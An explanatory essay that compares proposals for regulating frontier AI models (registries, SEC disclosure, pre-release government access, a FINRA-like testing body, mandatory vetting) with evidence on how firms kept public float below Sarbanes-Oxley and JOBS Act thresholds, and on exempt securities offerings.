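*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would have to file details of a model's size, training compute, data, general design, hardware, security and test results before giving the public access to it. They already have most of this information. The proposal leaves out licensing and mandatory standards, on the grounds that safety tests are still too immature for officials to enforce such rules with confidence.

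A developer would have to register a model that reached 10^26 operations, 10^14 tokens of training data, or 10^12 parameters active while the model runs. The threshold would be 10^23 operations for models that were trained mainly on data from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that were shown to make such work easier.

Having several thresholds makes avoidance harder. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 150 billion parameters on 10^14 tokens takes 9 × 10^25 operations. The model would fall outside California's law but not the registry, unless its developer also used less data.

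Developers release many versions of a model, so the registry would group them into families. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the most capable earlier one by, for example, 20 percent in size, compute or data. Otherwise the developer would report little more than the version's name. Read literally, this rule lets a developer double a model's training compute in four steps of 19 percent without making a full new entry. The required twice-yearly updates to entries should eventually reveal the growth, but comparing each version with the last full entry would be simpler.

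The registry would fine developers that didn't comply, possibly a percentage of their turnover, but the main pressure to comply would come from their customers. A phone maker that built an unregistered model into its products would face a fine itself, so it would ask for proof of registration. Banks and employers already make similar checks on their customers and workers. Officials would publish a searchable list of registered models and keep most other information confidential. If a model isn't on the list, a customer may have to rely on the developer's claim that it is below the thresholds. A written guarantee would help, because the customer could sue if it proved false.

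Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of that report, developed the argument further in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), which cites the registration of securities offerings, cars, pesticides and medical devices as precedents. Her main concern is that governments cannot regulate models they know nothing about. In 2023 she and two colleagues suggested a threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government's knowledge ended there, regardless of whether models became dangerous at that size. Developers would disclose only to the government and face penalties for fraud or serious omissions.

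Both versions adopt the rule that a company must file before it sells, and neither has officials judge a model's merit at registration. But because there is no waiting period, officials might receive an entry on the morning of the release.

Hadfield would also let the state suspend a model's registration if it discovered a serious enough risk. Business customers would then have to stop using the model, and their software might check its registration with every request. This brings her registry close to licensing. While the SEC can suspend a registration statement for being misleading, the state could suspend a model's registration because the model is dangerous, even if the developer had described it perfectly.

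The obvious objection to a registry is that outsiders would want the information in it. Training methods and data sources are trade secrets, and McKernon and colleagues warn that some of this information could help less careful groups build dangerous models. A database describing the security of every leading laboratory would also attract spies. McKernon and colleagues propose collecting as little information as possible and keeping it secure. That reduces the damage from a leak, but it also gives officials less information.

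### AI in company filings

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that public companies disclose serious AI incidents and how they manage AI risk in the reports they already file. The proposal is based on a 2023 SEC rule that requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four business days and describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Under the proposal, a bank might have to report that its AI model had mispriced loans, and a software company that it had lost access to a model its product depended on.

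Under the proposal, a company must report information that is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts weigh how likely an event is against how large its effects would be. A company can't avoid this duty by training a slightly smaller model, but releasing even a very dangerous model wouldn't by itself trigger a report. Like the SEC's rules, the proposal directs disclosures to investors and penalises misleading statements, but it doesn't include the SEC's control over when a sale can begin.

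Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 on the form for announcing important events. They used a language model to classify the filings with enough text, and about two-thirds were positive. Most concerned business deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up. This shows that companies use the form largely to announce good news, but it is weaker evidence that they are hiding serious incidents, since many may have had none to report.

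OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when the brief appeared in October 2025, so they would not have had to file any of these reports. Strauss and colleagues therefore also want to reverse changes made in 2012 that let large companies stay private for longer.

Public disclosure duties can also face a constitutional objection, because the First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of an SEC rule that required companies to say publicly if they had not found their products free of minerals that finance armed groups in central Africa. Courts are more willing to accept duties to publish plain facts. A requirement to publish a model's training compute would therefore probably survive a challenge more easily than a requirement to declare that the model could cause a catastrophe. Confidential filings are less open to this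 objection, but it can still apply to them.

### Access before release

Under President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government asks developers for access to their models instead of documents. The order directs federal agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Those partners may get the model well before the public does, so the government could have access more than 30 days before a general release. An unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier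 AI cybersecurity*.

The order calls for protecting confidential information and intellectual property, which addresses the trade-secret objection. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer would find it hard to build a model that scores just below the threshold, but it has little reason to try because it can decline to take part.

The government soon showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, an export control directive in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, says officials acted after another company told them about a jailbreak, not after a systematic evaluation. These officials had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations, so cooperating with government testers may give a developer little protection. The White House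 then put similar pressure on OpenAI, according to Lawfare, and the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms, funded by the industry and supervised by the SEC. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published by Demis Hassabis in July 2026, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so his own company would be among those it tested.

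The body proposed by Demis Hassabis would use a regularly updated set of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, regardless of where it was developed or whether its parameters were public. Hassabis would also encourage developers to publish model cards. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

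The comparison with FINRA is fairly loose. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, but it doesn't decide whether a company's shares are good enough to sell. Hassabis's body would eventually judge the product itself, which even the SEC doesn't do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to make that judgment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, because he wants a federal agency that would have the power from the start to block a model's release.

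A benchmark tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but its result is harder to predict. Developers would help design the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests later, so that developers can't train their models to do well on them. A developer that wanted to avoid review would instead aim for a low score, although Hassabis expects the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" to attract companies.

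Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and Trump had not yet reviewed the plan as of July 21, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reported that it was still unclear what tests the plan would require, who would pay for them and what the SEC would do. The SEC's experience is in judging financial disclosures, so without new staff it would struggle to evaluate a test for biological weapons risk.

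Critics on the left and right worry about giving a private body this much power. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* supports the idea but argues that any mandatory scheme should expire after five years unless Congress renews it, partly to stop it from becoming a cartel for the largest laboratories.

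The article also calls for meaningful government review of the body's decisions, citing a brokerage firm's long legal challenge to FINRA. Such review would be slow to help a developer whose model had failed. If an appeal took six months, rivals might release better models in the meantime, and the developer would lose most of the benefit of winning.

### Mandatory vetting

Sexton thinks a voluntary scheme is too weak, because a developer can leave at any time, and finds the current use of export controls too arbitrary. He wants an independent evaluator to decide whether each new frontier model is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. The evaluator could be the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or a private verification organization like those in the FRONTIER Act. Sexton points out that the bill itself doesn't require anyone to decide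 whether to block a model before its release.

Sexton's plan is a form of licensing. A securities registration statement takes effect after 20 days if officials do nothing, but his plan sets no deadline, so a model would presumably have to wait until the evaluator reached a decision. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. He concedes that government agencies can take years over decisions while developers release models every few months, and that a president could misuse the power to block releases. Private verifiers might be quicker and less political, but the companies they judge would be paying them.

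A more basic difficulty is that nobody yet knows how reliably passing a safety test shows that a model is safe. McKernon and colleagues rejected mandatory standards in 2024 for this reason, and Hadfield still described safety testing as largely improvised in 2026. Catching a model helping to design a weapon is good grounds for blocking it, but a test that finds nothing may only mean that the evaluator asked the wrong questions. Sexton accepts that a finding of safety is a judgment, not a scientific fact, and wants evaluation to continue after release.

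### Whom a prospectus protects

A prospectus protects investors because they can choose whether to buy. If it reveals that a company is about to lose its biggest customer, they can refuse to buy the shares or offer less for them, so the company raises less money.

People harmed by an AI model may never have dealt with its developer. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients had no chance to refuse the model or pay less for it. Customers who read about the danger would have little reason to pay less, because others would suffer the harm. A report that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws might even attract customers. The remedy in the Securities Act wouldn't help the patients either, because it compensates buyers for a fall in the value of what they bought.

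The same problem affects disclosure to investors. Suppose a company worth $500 billion develops a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage to the public. If the damage occurred, the company would have to pay only $1 billion of it. The expected damage is $500 million, but the expected cost to shareholders is $10 million, or 0.002 percent of the company's value. A reasonable investor could ignore a cost that small, so the company might have no duty to report a risk that the public would consider very serious.

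Developers also know less about their products than most companies selling shares know about theirs, because, as Hadfield stresses, nobody fully understands how large models work. A developer could therefore publish an honest and complete report that was wrong about the danger, and liability for misstatements would not help.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that people other than buyers also use the reports. Strauss and colleagues argue that public filings give auditors, insurers and researchers information they need for their work. An insurer could charge a careless developer more. A report could also help the hospital's patients in court, even if they had never read it, by showing that the developer knew about the danger. Regulators could compare reports and notice that one company had found a dangerous ability that its rivals hadn't tested for.

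This is a good reply, but it depends on other laws. Insurers will care about harm to the public only if developers have to pay for it. If courts treat a developer's test results as evidence against it, the developer has a reason to test less, unless the law specifies which tests it must run. The reply also conflicts with keeping filings confidential, the usual answer to worries about trade secrets and security. Insurers and researchers couldn't use a confidential registry, and injured people would probably need a court order to see it.

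Hadfield's registry largely avoids the objection about buyers, because they would only have to check that a model is registered, not judge whether it is safe. Government experts would read the disclosures, but only for models that developers had registered, so they would miss a developer that stayed below the thresholds or falsely claimed to.

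## Sarbanes-Oxley and firms that kept their public float low

A company that has sold shares to the American public must keep filing annual and quarterly reports with the SEC, and it states its public float on the first page of the annual report. Researchers can therefore count the companies on each side of a threshold before and after a rule takes effect.

Two studies find that some companies kept their public float low to avoid heavier duties, but they differ on how much this matters. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found significant bunching of firms below three thresholds and inferred substantial costs from it. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found modest bunching at one of those thresholds and almost none there after 2009.

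### What began at each threshold

A company's public float is the market value of the shares held by outsiders. The company calculates it once a year, as of the last business day of its second fiscal quarter, and excludes shares held by affiliates, who are generally managers, directors and holders of large blocks.

In 1992 the SEC created a category of "small business issuers", companies with a float and annual revenue both below $25 million. They could file shorter reports, with less about their finances, owners and executive pay. In a 2022 working paper, Ewens and colleagues found that the computer files of these companies' annual reports were 27 percent smaller than those of similar companies outside the category. In 2008 the SEC extended the lighter disclosure rules to companies with a float of up to $75 million, and the $25 million threshold lapsed.

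The $75 million threshold dates from 2002, when the SEC gave companies below it more time to file their reports. It soon became much more important because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed that year after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 of the act covers internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve every large payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls each year, and section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine them too and attest to their quality. Many researchers consider the auditor's attestation the most expensive part of the act, especially for small companies.

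The act did not exempt small companies. The SEC required companies with a public float of $75 million or more to comply from 2004 and gave smaller ones an extra year, which it repeatedly extended. Small companies had to begin the managers' assessment in 2007, but in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's attestation. A company that had once reached $75 million kept the heavier duties until its float fell below $50 million (before 2005, below $25 million). Therefore, only companies that had never reached $75 million had a reason to stay just under it.

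The $700 million threshold became most important in 2012, with the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act. The act gives newly listed companies with revenue below about $1 billion up to five years of lighter duties as "emerging growth companies". They can provide fewer years of audited accounts, disclose less about executive pay, adopt new accounting standards later and skip the auditor's attestation. A company loses this status early if its float exceeds $700 million, and cannot regain it.

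### Counting companies on each side

Ewens and colleagues used a program to collect the public float that listed US companies reported in their annual filings from 1994 to 2018. They kept only companies near each threshold that had been below it the year before and so had something to lose by crossing it. They then compared years when the threshold mattered with years when it did not.

| Threshold | Years with the rule | Comparison years | Main duties above the threshold |
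|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | 2009–2018 | Full disclosure |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | 1994–2002 | Section 404 and faster filing |
| $700 million | 2012–2018 | 1997–2011 | Full disclosure, the auditor's attestation and other duties for new companies |

In the years with the rule, the number of companies dropped sharply just above each threshold, whereas in the comparison years it declined smoothly. Ewens and colleagues ran the same test at $15 million, $60 million and $500 million, where no duty began, and found no bunching. These placebo tests make it unlikely that a general change in the sizes of listed companies caused the drops at the real thresholds.

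From 2007, companies below the $700 million threshold could file their reports later than larger ones, but no bunching appeared there until the JOBS Act added the other benefits in 2012. Companies of that size apparently did not think it worth keeping their float low to avoid a duty as light as filing a few days earlier.

### How companies held their float down

A company can reduce its float by shrinking the business, by replacing shares with debt, or by moving shares from outsiders to insiders. Ewens and colleagues investigated which method companies used by comparing those just below each threshold with those just above it, and checking whether the differences were larger in the years when the rule applied.

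The main difference was that companies just below the thresholds had borrowed more relative to their assets. They had also paid more to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. A company that borrows money to buy back shares from outsiders directly lowers its float. Ewens and colleagues found no significant change in investment, profitability, total assets or insider ownership, which suggests that companies changed their financing rather than their operations.

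They also found that companies just below a threshold released more bad news in the second fiscal quarter, when float is measured under the SEC's rules, but not in the third. Bad news lowers the share price, and so the float. A company that had a bad year would be as likely to report it in the third quarter, so the timing suggests that some managers chose when to release bad news. The evidence on debt is weaker than the evidence of bunching. At $700 million it comes from only 235 annual observations, and at $25 million it is only weakly significant, so the study could easily have missed a small change in investment.

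Earlier accounting research, which Dharmapala summarizes, does find such a change. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) compared 806 companies that reported being below the $75 million threshold between 2003 and 2005 with 485 fairly small companies above it. Those below the threshold invested less, paid out more and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also disclosed more negative news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter. Ewens and colleagues doubt that reporting lower earnings would reduce a company's float, because most companies announce second-quarter earnings after the day they measure it.

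How much avoidance harms the public depends on which of the two results on investment holds. If companies only borrow more and buy back shares, the public loses the auditor's attestation but little else. If they also build fewer factories, the threshold slows the growth of the small companies that the exemption was supposed to help. Ewens and colleagues had a larger sample and compared years with and without the rule, but Gao and colleagues studied the years when the pressure was greatest.

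A company can also lower its reported float, which excludes affiliates' shares, by changing who counts as an affiliate. Companies typically count anyone who owns 10 percent or more of the shares, but some use 5 percent. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 million, its managers own 15 percent, and two investment funds own 8 and 6 percent. With a 10 percent cutoff, the float excludes only the managers' shares and is $85 million. With a 5 percent cutoff, both funds also become affiliates and the float falls to $71 million, below the threshold.

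Gao (2016) found signs of this in a study of 716 companies with a total share value of $75 million to $150 million. Gao used ownership data to estimate the float each company should have reported, then compared it with the float it did report. Companies that could expect higher costs under section 404 counted more shares as belonging to affiliates. Reclassifying shares is the clearest case of threshold gaming among these methods because it changes neither the business nor its finances, but a bunching study cannot distinguish it from a real buyback.

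### When avoiding the threshold pays

Ewens and colleagues assume that every company has a best mix of debt and shares, and so a float that it would choose if no rule depended on float. Reducing float to get below a threshold means taking on more debt than is good for the company. A company does this if departing from its best mix costs less per year than the rule would.

They write the cost of the distortion as:

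cost = ½ × β × η × q × r² × z × (1 − T/z)²

Here z is the float the company would choose without the rule, T is the threshold, and r is the interest rate on the company's debt. The ratio η is the company's float divided by the book value of its assets, and q is its market value divided by the same book value. The parameter β measures how quickly extra debt becomes harmful, and comes from research by Binsbergen, Graham and Yang.

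Suppose a company called Hazel would choose a float of $85 million without the threshold. That figure is assumed, and the other values are the working paper's for companies near the $75 million threshold: β = 4.733, η = 0.88, q = 1.68 and r = 9.3 percent. To reach $75 million, Hazel borrows about $10 million and buys back shares. The interest is about $930,000 a year, but most of that isn't a loss to the owners, because the company has returned $10 million to them. Hazel does lose some safety in a bad year and some room to borrow later, which by the formula amounts to about $36,000 a year.

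Ewens and colleagues estimate that the duties that apply above a public float of $75 million cost about $122,000 a year, so Hazel gains about $86,000 by staying below that threshold. The calculation changes quickly as the company grows.

| Float the company would choose (assumed) | Annual cost of getting down to $75 million | Better choice if the rule costs $122,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $9,000 | Stay below |
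| $85 million | $36,000 | Stay below |
| $94.5 million | $122,000 | No difference |
| $110 million | $337,000 | Cross |

The cost depends on the square of the distance between a company's float and the float it would prefer, so moving twice as far costs almost four times as much. Companies don't stay below a threshold forever because their preferred float rises as they grow, which makes the distortion more expensive each year. "You're going to cross that threshold eventually," Ewens told Columbia Business School. Most of the companies in the sample stayed below a threshold for only a few years.

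### From a cluster to a cost

In practice, researchers have to work in the opposite direction, because they don't know what the rule costs but can estimate how far companies moved to avoid it. In the simplest case, every company avoiding the rule sits exactly at the threshold, forming a spike that is easy to count. With public float, these companies are harder to count because share prices move. If Hazel aimed for exactly $75 million and its share price then rose 5 percent, its float would be almost $79 million. Cautious companies therefore aim lower, which spreads out the cluster.

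Ewens and colleagues deal with this by looking at the share of companies at or below each level of float. When companies move down from above the threshold, that share rises above its level in the comparison years, and on a graph the gap between the two lines has roughly the shape of a triangle. The base of the triangle is D, the greatest distance that a company is willing to move. Its height is f × D, where f is the share of companies found in each million dollars of float near the threshold in the comparison years. The area A is half the base times the height, which gives:

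A = ½ × f × D², and so D = √(2A / f)

Some companies don't respond at all, perhaps because a controlling owner refuses to take on more debt. The remaining companies must then have moved further to produce the same area. If α is the share that doesn't respond, the formula becomes:

D = √(2A / ((1 − α) × f))

In an invented example, each million dollars of float near the threshold contains 1 percent of the companies, and the area of the gap is 0.44. D would be about $9.4 million if every company responded and $20 million if 78 percent did not. The 78 percent is the working paper's estimate for the $75 million threshold, based on the number of companies that remained just above it even though they would have benefited from avoiding the rule.

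| Threshold | Highest float at which avoidance paid | Distance above the threshold | Share of companies not responding | Annual cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $27.0 million | 8% | 48% | $26,000 |
| $75 million | $94.5 million | 26% | 78% | $122,000 |
| $700 million | $838.3 million | 20% | 53% | $713,000 |

These costs include lawyers' and auditors' fees, managers' time and the harm from revealing information to rivals, minus any benefit to the company, such as cheaper capital from investors who trust its accounts. They leave out benefits to everyone else, so a rule that costs companies $122,000 a year may still be worth having if it prevents enough fraud.

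At the working paper's discount rate of 7 percent, a cost of $122,000 a year forever has a present value of about $1.7 million, or 1.8 percent of a $94.5 million float. The published article gives 1.2 to 1.8 percent of market value for companies near the three thresholds. The working paper's percentages are lower, at 0.6 to 0.8 percent, because it divides by the value of the whole firm.

The published estimate of the cost to the median listed company is 4.3 percent of market value, compared with 4.1 percent in the working paper. This estimate is less certain than those for companies near the thresholds. The median company has a float of $102 million, and the 4.1 percent corresponds to a cost of $293,000 a year. Ewens and colleagues calculated that cost by scaling down the one they had found for newly listed companies near $700 million. Scaling from the two lower thresholds instead gives $45,000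 a year for disclosure and $126,000 for section 404, which together correspond to about 2.4 percent of market value. The published article reports a range of 2.1 to 6.3 percent under different ways of scaling.

The share of companies that don't respond matters even more. If Ewens and colleagues had assumed that all companies near $75 million were free to respond, the same area would have implied an annual cost of about $30,000 instead of $122,000. The higher figure assumes that the companies that didn't respond wanted to avoid the rule but couldn't. Some may instead have stayed above the threshold because the rule cost them little, and a few companies below it voluntarily hired auditors to attest to their controls. The published article allows for this by giving a lower figure for the median company, at least 2.3 percent, which assumes that nothing prevented companies from avoiding the rules.

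### Other estimates of the cost

Companies' own estimates are much higher. In an SEC survey, companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 a year for section 404, including $150,000 for the auditor's attestation. Companies have a reason to exaggerate when they hope a regulator will relax a rule, and their answers can vary widely. When the SEC was considering faster filing, 46 companies with a float of about $75 million gave estimates from $12,500 to $5 million. Ewens and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on what companies did, but their figures would be lower than a survey's even if companies didn't exaggerate, because they subtract the benefits.

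Avoidance also makes costs harder to measure by other methods. Comparing companies just above $75 million with those just below is reliable only if the two groups are otherwise alike. They won't be if the companies facing the highest costs have moved below, because those still above will be the ones that can comply cheaply. To address this, Iliev (2010), in a study of 301 companies, used their float in 2002, before they could have adjusted it, to predict which side of the threshold they would be on in 2004. According to Ewens and colleagues, he found that section 404 raised audit fees by 98 percent. For a company with a float near $94.5 million, that is about $132,000 a year, which is close to their own estimate, although his figure covers only audit fees and theirs is the net cost of the whole package.

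Firms also have reasons besides fees to avoid disclosure. Ewens and colleagues cite research by Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018) on how private firms in Europe manage their size to minimize "proprietary costs", the harm from competitors seeing a company's figures. Private firms have no public share price to hold down, so they have to manage their size through other measures. The American estimates include proprietary costs but can't separate them from audit fees. The distinction matters to regulators because simpler forms would reduce the fees but wouldn't help a company that wants to keep its profit margins secret.

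### A much smaller response

Dharmapala collected about 161,000 annual float figures from 23,719 companies and other reporting entities for 1993 to 2015, and studied those between $50 million and $150 million. He sorted them into bands $1 million wide and fitted a smooth curve to the number of companies in each band, leaving out the bands from $66 million to $83 million. He used the curve to estimate how many companies would be near the threshold without the rule.

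From 1993 to 2002 he found no bunching. From 2003 to 2015 there were 1,272 annual reports with a float between $66 million and $75 million, when the curve predicted about 1,121. The excess was therefore about 151 reports, or about 12 a year. He converts the excess into a distance with a simpler formula:

b = B / f

B, the excess number of reports, is 151, and f, the expected number in each $1 million band, is about 125 with nine bands. B divided by f is therefore about 1.2. If every company responded to the threshold, the companies that moved below it were those that would otherwise have had a float of up to $76.2 million. Ewens and colleagues put this limit at $94.5 million.

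Part of this difference comes from the years each study covers. In Dharmapala's data, almost all the bunching occurred from 2003 to 2009, so including the next six years lowers his average. Ewens and colleagues used only 2003 to 2007. They also adjusted for companies that don't respond, while Dharmapala's formula makes no such adjustment. By a rough calculation, if all 151 excess reports came from the first seven years, and the number of companies near the threshold was about the same each year, the average distance moved in those years would be about $2.2 million. If only 22 percent of companies responded, those companies would have moved by up to about $10 million. These two differences would explain about half of the gap, and the rest probably comes from which companies each study included and how it measured the bunching.

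The disagreement about cost is more basic. Dharmapala argues that one can't infer a rule's cost from bunching alone, because few companies will avoid even an expensive rule if reducing their float costs more. Ewens and colleagues estimate the cost of reducing float, but only by assuming that companies do it entirely with debt and that the harm from too much debt follows a particular formula. Dharmapala calls these assumptions strong. If many companies instead lowered their float by reclassifying a large shareholder as an affiliate, which costs almost nothing, the formula would overstate the cost of reducing float, and therefore how much they were willing to pay to avoid the rule.

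Dharmapala nevertheless concludes that his results cast some doubt on claims that the rules are very burdensome. The accounting studies suggest that companies can manage their float without great expense, so more of them would presumably have kept it below $75 million if crossing that line were ruinous. His conclusion is compatible with the lower figures from Ewens and colleagues. A cost of $122,000 a year is about 1.3 percent of operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation for a company at the edge of the bunching range, which probably wouldn't decide the company's future. The same cost looks much larger as a share of market value because that calculation adds up the costs of every future year.

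Adding up the cost over future years is reasonable only if it lasts, and the two studies are harder to reconcile on whether it does. Dharmapala finds almost no bunching at $75 million from 2010 to 2015. Ewens and colleagues estimate that the annual cost at that threshold was $156,000 from 2008 to 2018, slightly more than before, although by then crossing it also required fuller disclosure. Because their estimate pools all 11 years, strong bunching in 2008 and 2009 could hide a later decline.

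If the bunching did fade, a more likely reason than legal uncertainty is that the attestation became cheaper. In 2007 the body that oversees auditors introduced a new standard, apparently to lower the attestation's cost, and a company that has fixed its controls once doesn't have to pay for that again. From 2012 the JOBS Act also exempted many newly listed companies from the attestation even above $75 million, so fewer companies had a reason to stay below that threshold. Legal uncertainty can't explain the fading, because Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010, which should have made staying below the threshold more attractive. Bunching in the first few years of any new disclosure rule may likewise exaggerate the response that regulators will see later.

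### Staying off the stock market

A company can avoid all these rules by not listing its shares. Ewens and colleagues tested how often this happened using data on 21,066 venture-backed American companies. Higher regulatory costs made a company less likely to list, but removing all the measured costs would have raised the average chance of listing in a given year after 2000 only from 0.95 to 1.4 percent. These costs therefore explain about 7 percent of the decline in listings since the 1990s. Removing section 404 alone would have made almost no difference, because 82 percent of these companies would have had a public float below $75 million when they listed.

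They found no sign that the rules drove listed companies to go private. One reason may be that a company pays much of the cost of new controls at the start and can't recover that money by leaving the market. Dharmapala points to a 2009 study by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, whose figures imply that private buyers took over about 12 more small listed companies a year just after the act passed, roughly the number he found bunching each year. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of companies that complied. Sarbanes-Oxley also affected foreign companies' decisions about listing in the United States.

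### The SEC's 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing most of these thresholds with a single, much higher one. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would sort companies into large accelerated filers, which would have the full set of duties, and non-accelerated filers, which would have lighter ones. The float threshold for large accelerated filers would rise from $700 million to $2 billion, and only they would need the auditor's attestation. The public could comment on the proposal until July 20.

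The lighter category would cover about 80.8 percent of public companies, up from 64.6 percent, according to Mondaq. The SEC estimates that companies in the upper category would still account for about 93.5 percent of total public float, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Most of investors' money would therefore remain in companies with the full duties.

Crossing the one remaining threshold, $2 billion, would greatly increase a company's duties. Besides getting the attestation, it would have to describe its main risks in its annual report, give more detail on executive pay and hold shareholder votes on that pay. The SEC's economic analysis covers the benefits and costs of ending the attestation for more companies, as well as alternatives to the $2 billion threshold.

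The bunching research allows a rough guess at how companies might respond to a $2 billion threshold. If the cost of the full duties grows with company size as Ewens and colleagues estimated, it would be about $1 million a year at that threshold. With their values for companies near $700 million, a company would gain by staying below the threshold if its preferred float was no more than about $2.27 billion, or 14 percent above it. The equivalent figures were 20 percent at $700 million and 26 percent at $75 million. The range is narrower relative to company size at higher thresholds because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. This guess assumes that older companies would behave like newly listed ones and value these duties in the same way.

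The proposal would also have companies calculate their float using the average share price over the last ten trading days of the second quarter instead of the price on one day, so a brief fall in the share price would matter less. The heavier duties would begin only once a company's float had exceeded $2 billion for two years in a row and the company had filed reports for at least 60 months, up from 12, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

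The two-year test protects a company whose share price rises for a few months and then falls back. It also makes deliberate avoidance easier, because a company that had never entered the upper category could stay out by getting its float below $2 billion every second year. Averaging the share price wouldn't prevent this, because the company would still count outsiders' shares on a single day. It could buy some back shortly before that day or classify another large shareholder as an affiliate. Either averaging the float itself over several years or setting a fixed rule on which shareholders count as affiliates would make both methods less effective.

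## Securities offerings kept out of registration

Companies that manage their public float have already registered shares with the SEC, but many others raise money only through exempt offerings. Each exemption has its own conditions, such as a cap on the amount raised or a limit on who may buy, and its own document requirements. A company that wants to raise $4 million can often choose among several exemptions, some of which require no disclosure document.

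A company that sells shares without registering them can still come under the SEC's reporting rules later if enough people end up holding them. Facebook was approaching that number of shareholders in 2011, when Goldman Sachs planned to sell Facebook shares through a vehicle that would count as a single shareholder.

### The exemptions and their documents

Regulation D, the most widely used set of exemptions, is based on the idea that some investors can look after themselves. The SEC calls them accredited investors. Individuals usually qualify through an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. About 13 percent of Americans qualify, according to the SEC's *Staff Report* (2025).

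Under Rule 506(b), a company can raise any amount from any number of accredited investors, as long as it doesn't advertise. It can also sell to up to 35 other people in any 90-day period if they understand investing, but it must give them a disclosure document with financial statements. If every buyer is accredited, the rule doesn't require any disclosure to them. Rule 506(c) allows advertising, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to check. Rule 504 allows sales of up to $10 million a year to any kind of buyer, subject to state law.

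Under all three rules, a company only has to send the SEC a short notice within 15 days of the first sale. A company that never files it still keeps its exemption, so official counts may miss some offerings, as the SEC's *Market Statistics of Exempt Offerings under Regulations A, D, and Crowdfunding* (2025) warns.

Regulation A works more like a small public offering. The company files an offering statement and can't sell until SEC staff have qualified it. Companies can raise more under Tier 2 than under Tier 1, but they must provide audited accounts and file regular reports afterward. In return, they don't have to register the offering with each state. Regulation Crowdfunding lets companies sell to the general public through a registered website or broker.

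| Exemption | Ceiling in 12 months | Main documents | Raised by companies, fiscal 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 506(b) | None | Notice after first sale; disclosure document for non-accredited buyers only | $378 billion |
| Rule 506(c) | None | Notice after first sale | $24 billion |
| Rule 504 | $10 million | Notice after first sale; state law may require more | $300 million |
| Regulation A, Tier 1 | $20 million | Offering statement with two years of accounts; exit report | $1.2 billion for both tiers |
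| Regulation A, Tier 2 | $75 million | Offering statement with two years of audited accounts; annual, half-yearly and current reports | Included above |
| Crowdfunding | $5 million | Offering document with accounts; progress and annual reports | $235 million |

The amounts come from the SEC's staff report and leave out investment funds. They also leave out offshore sales and resales to large institutions, which together raised about $1 trillion for companies.

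### Why companies choose the exemption without a document

Companies raised about 335 times as much under Rule 506 as under Regulation A. Published totals for Regulation D often look larger, such as the $2.4 trillion for 2025 given in *Public & Private Offerings* (Dunshee, 2026). But most money raised under Regulation D goes to investment funds, which pool investors' money, rather than to companies that make or sell things.

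Comparing the dollars raised exaggerates how many companies are avoiding disclosure, because a company that wants to raise $300 million can't use Regulation A. Counting offerings is fairer. In 2024, companies and funds reported 32,554 new offerings under Regulation D, SEC staff qualified 102 under Regulation A, and companies completed 552 crowdfunding offerings. Slightly more than half of Regulation D offerings come from companies other than funds, so those companies reported well over a hundred offerings for every one qualified under Regulation A.

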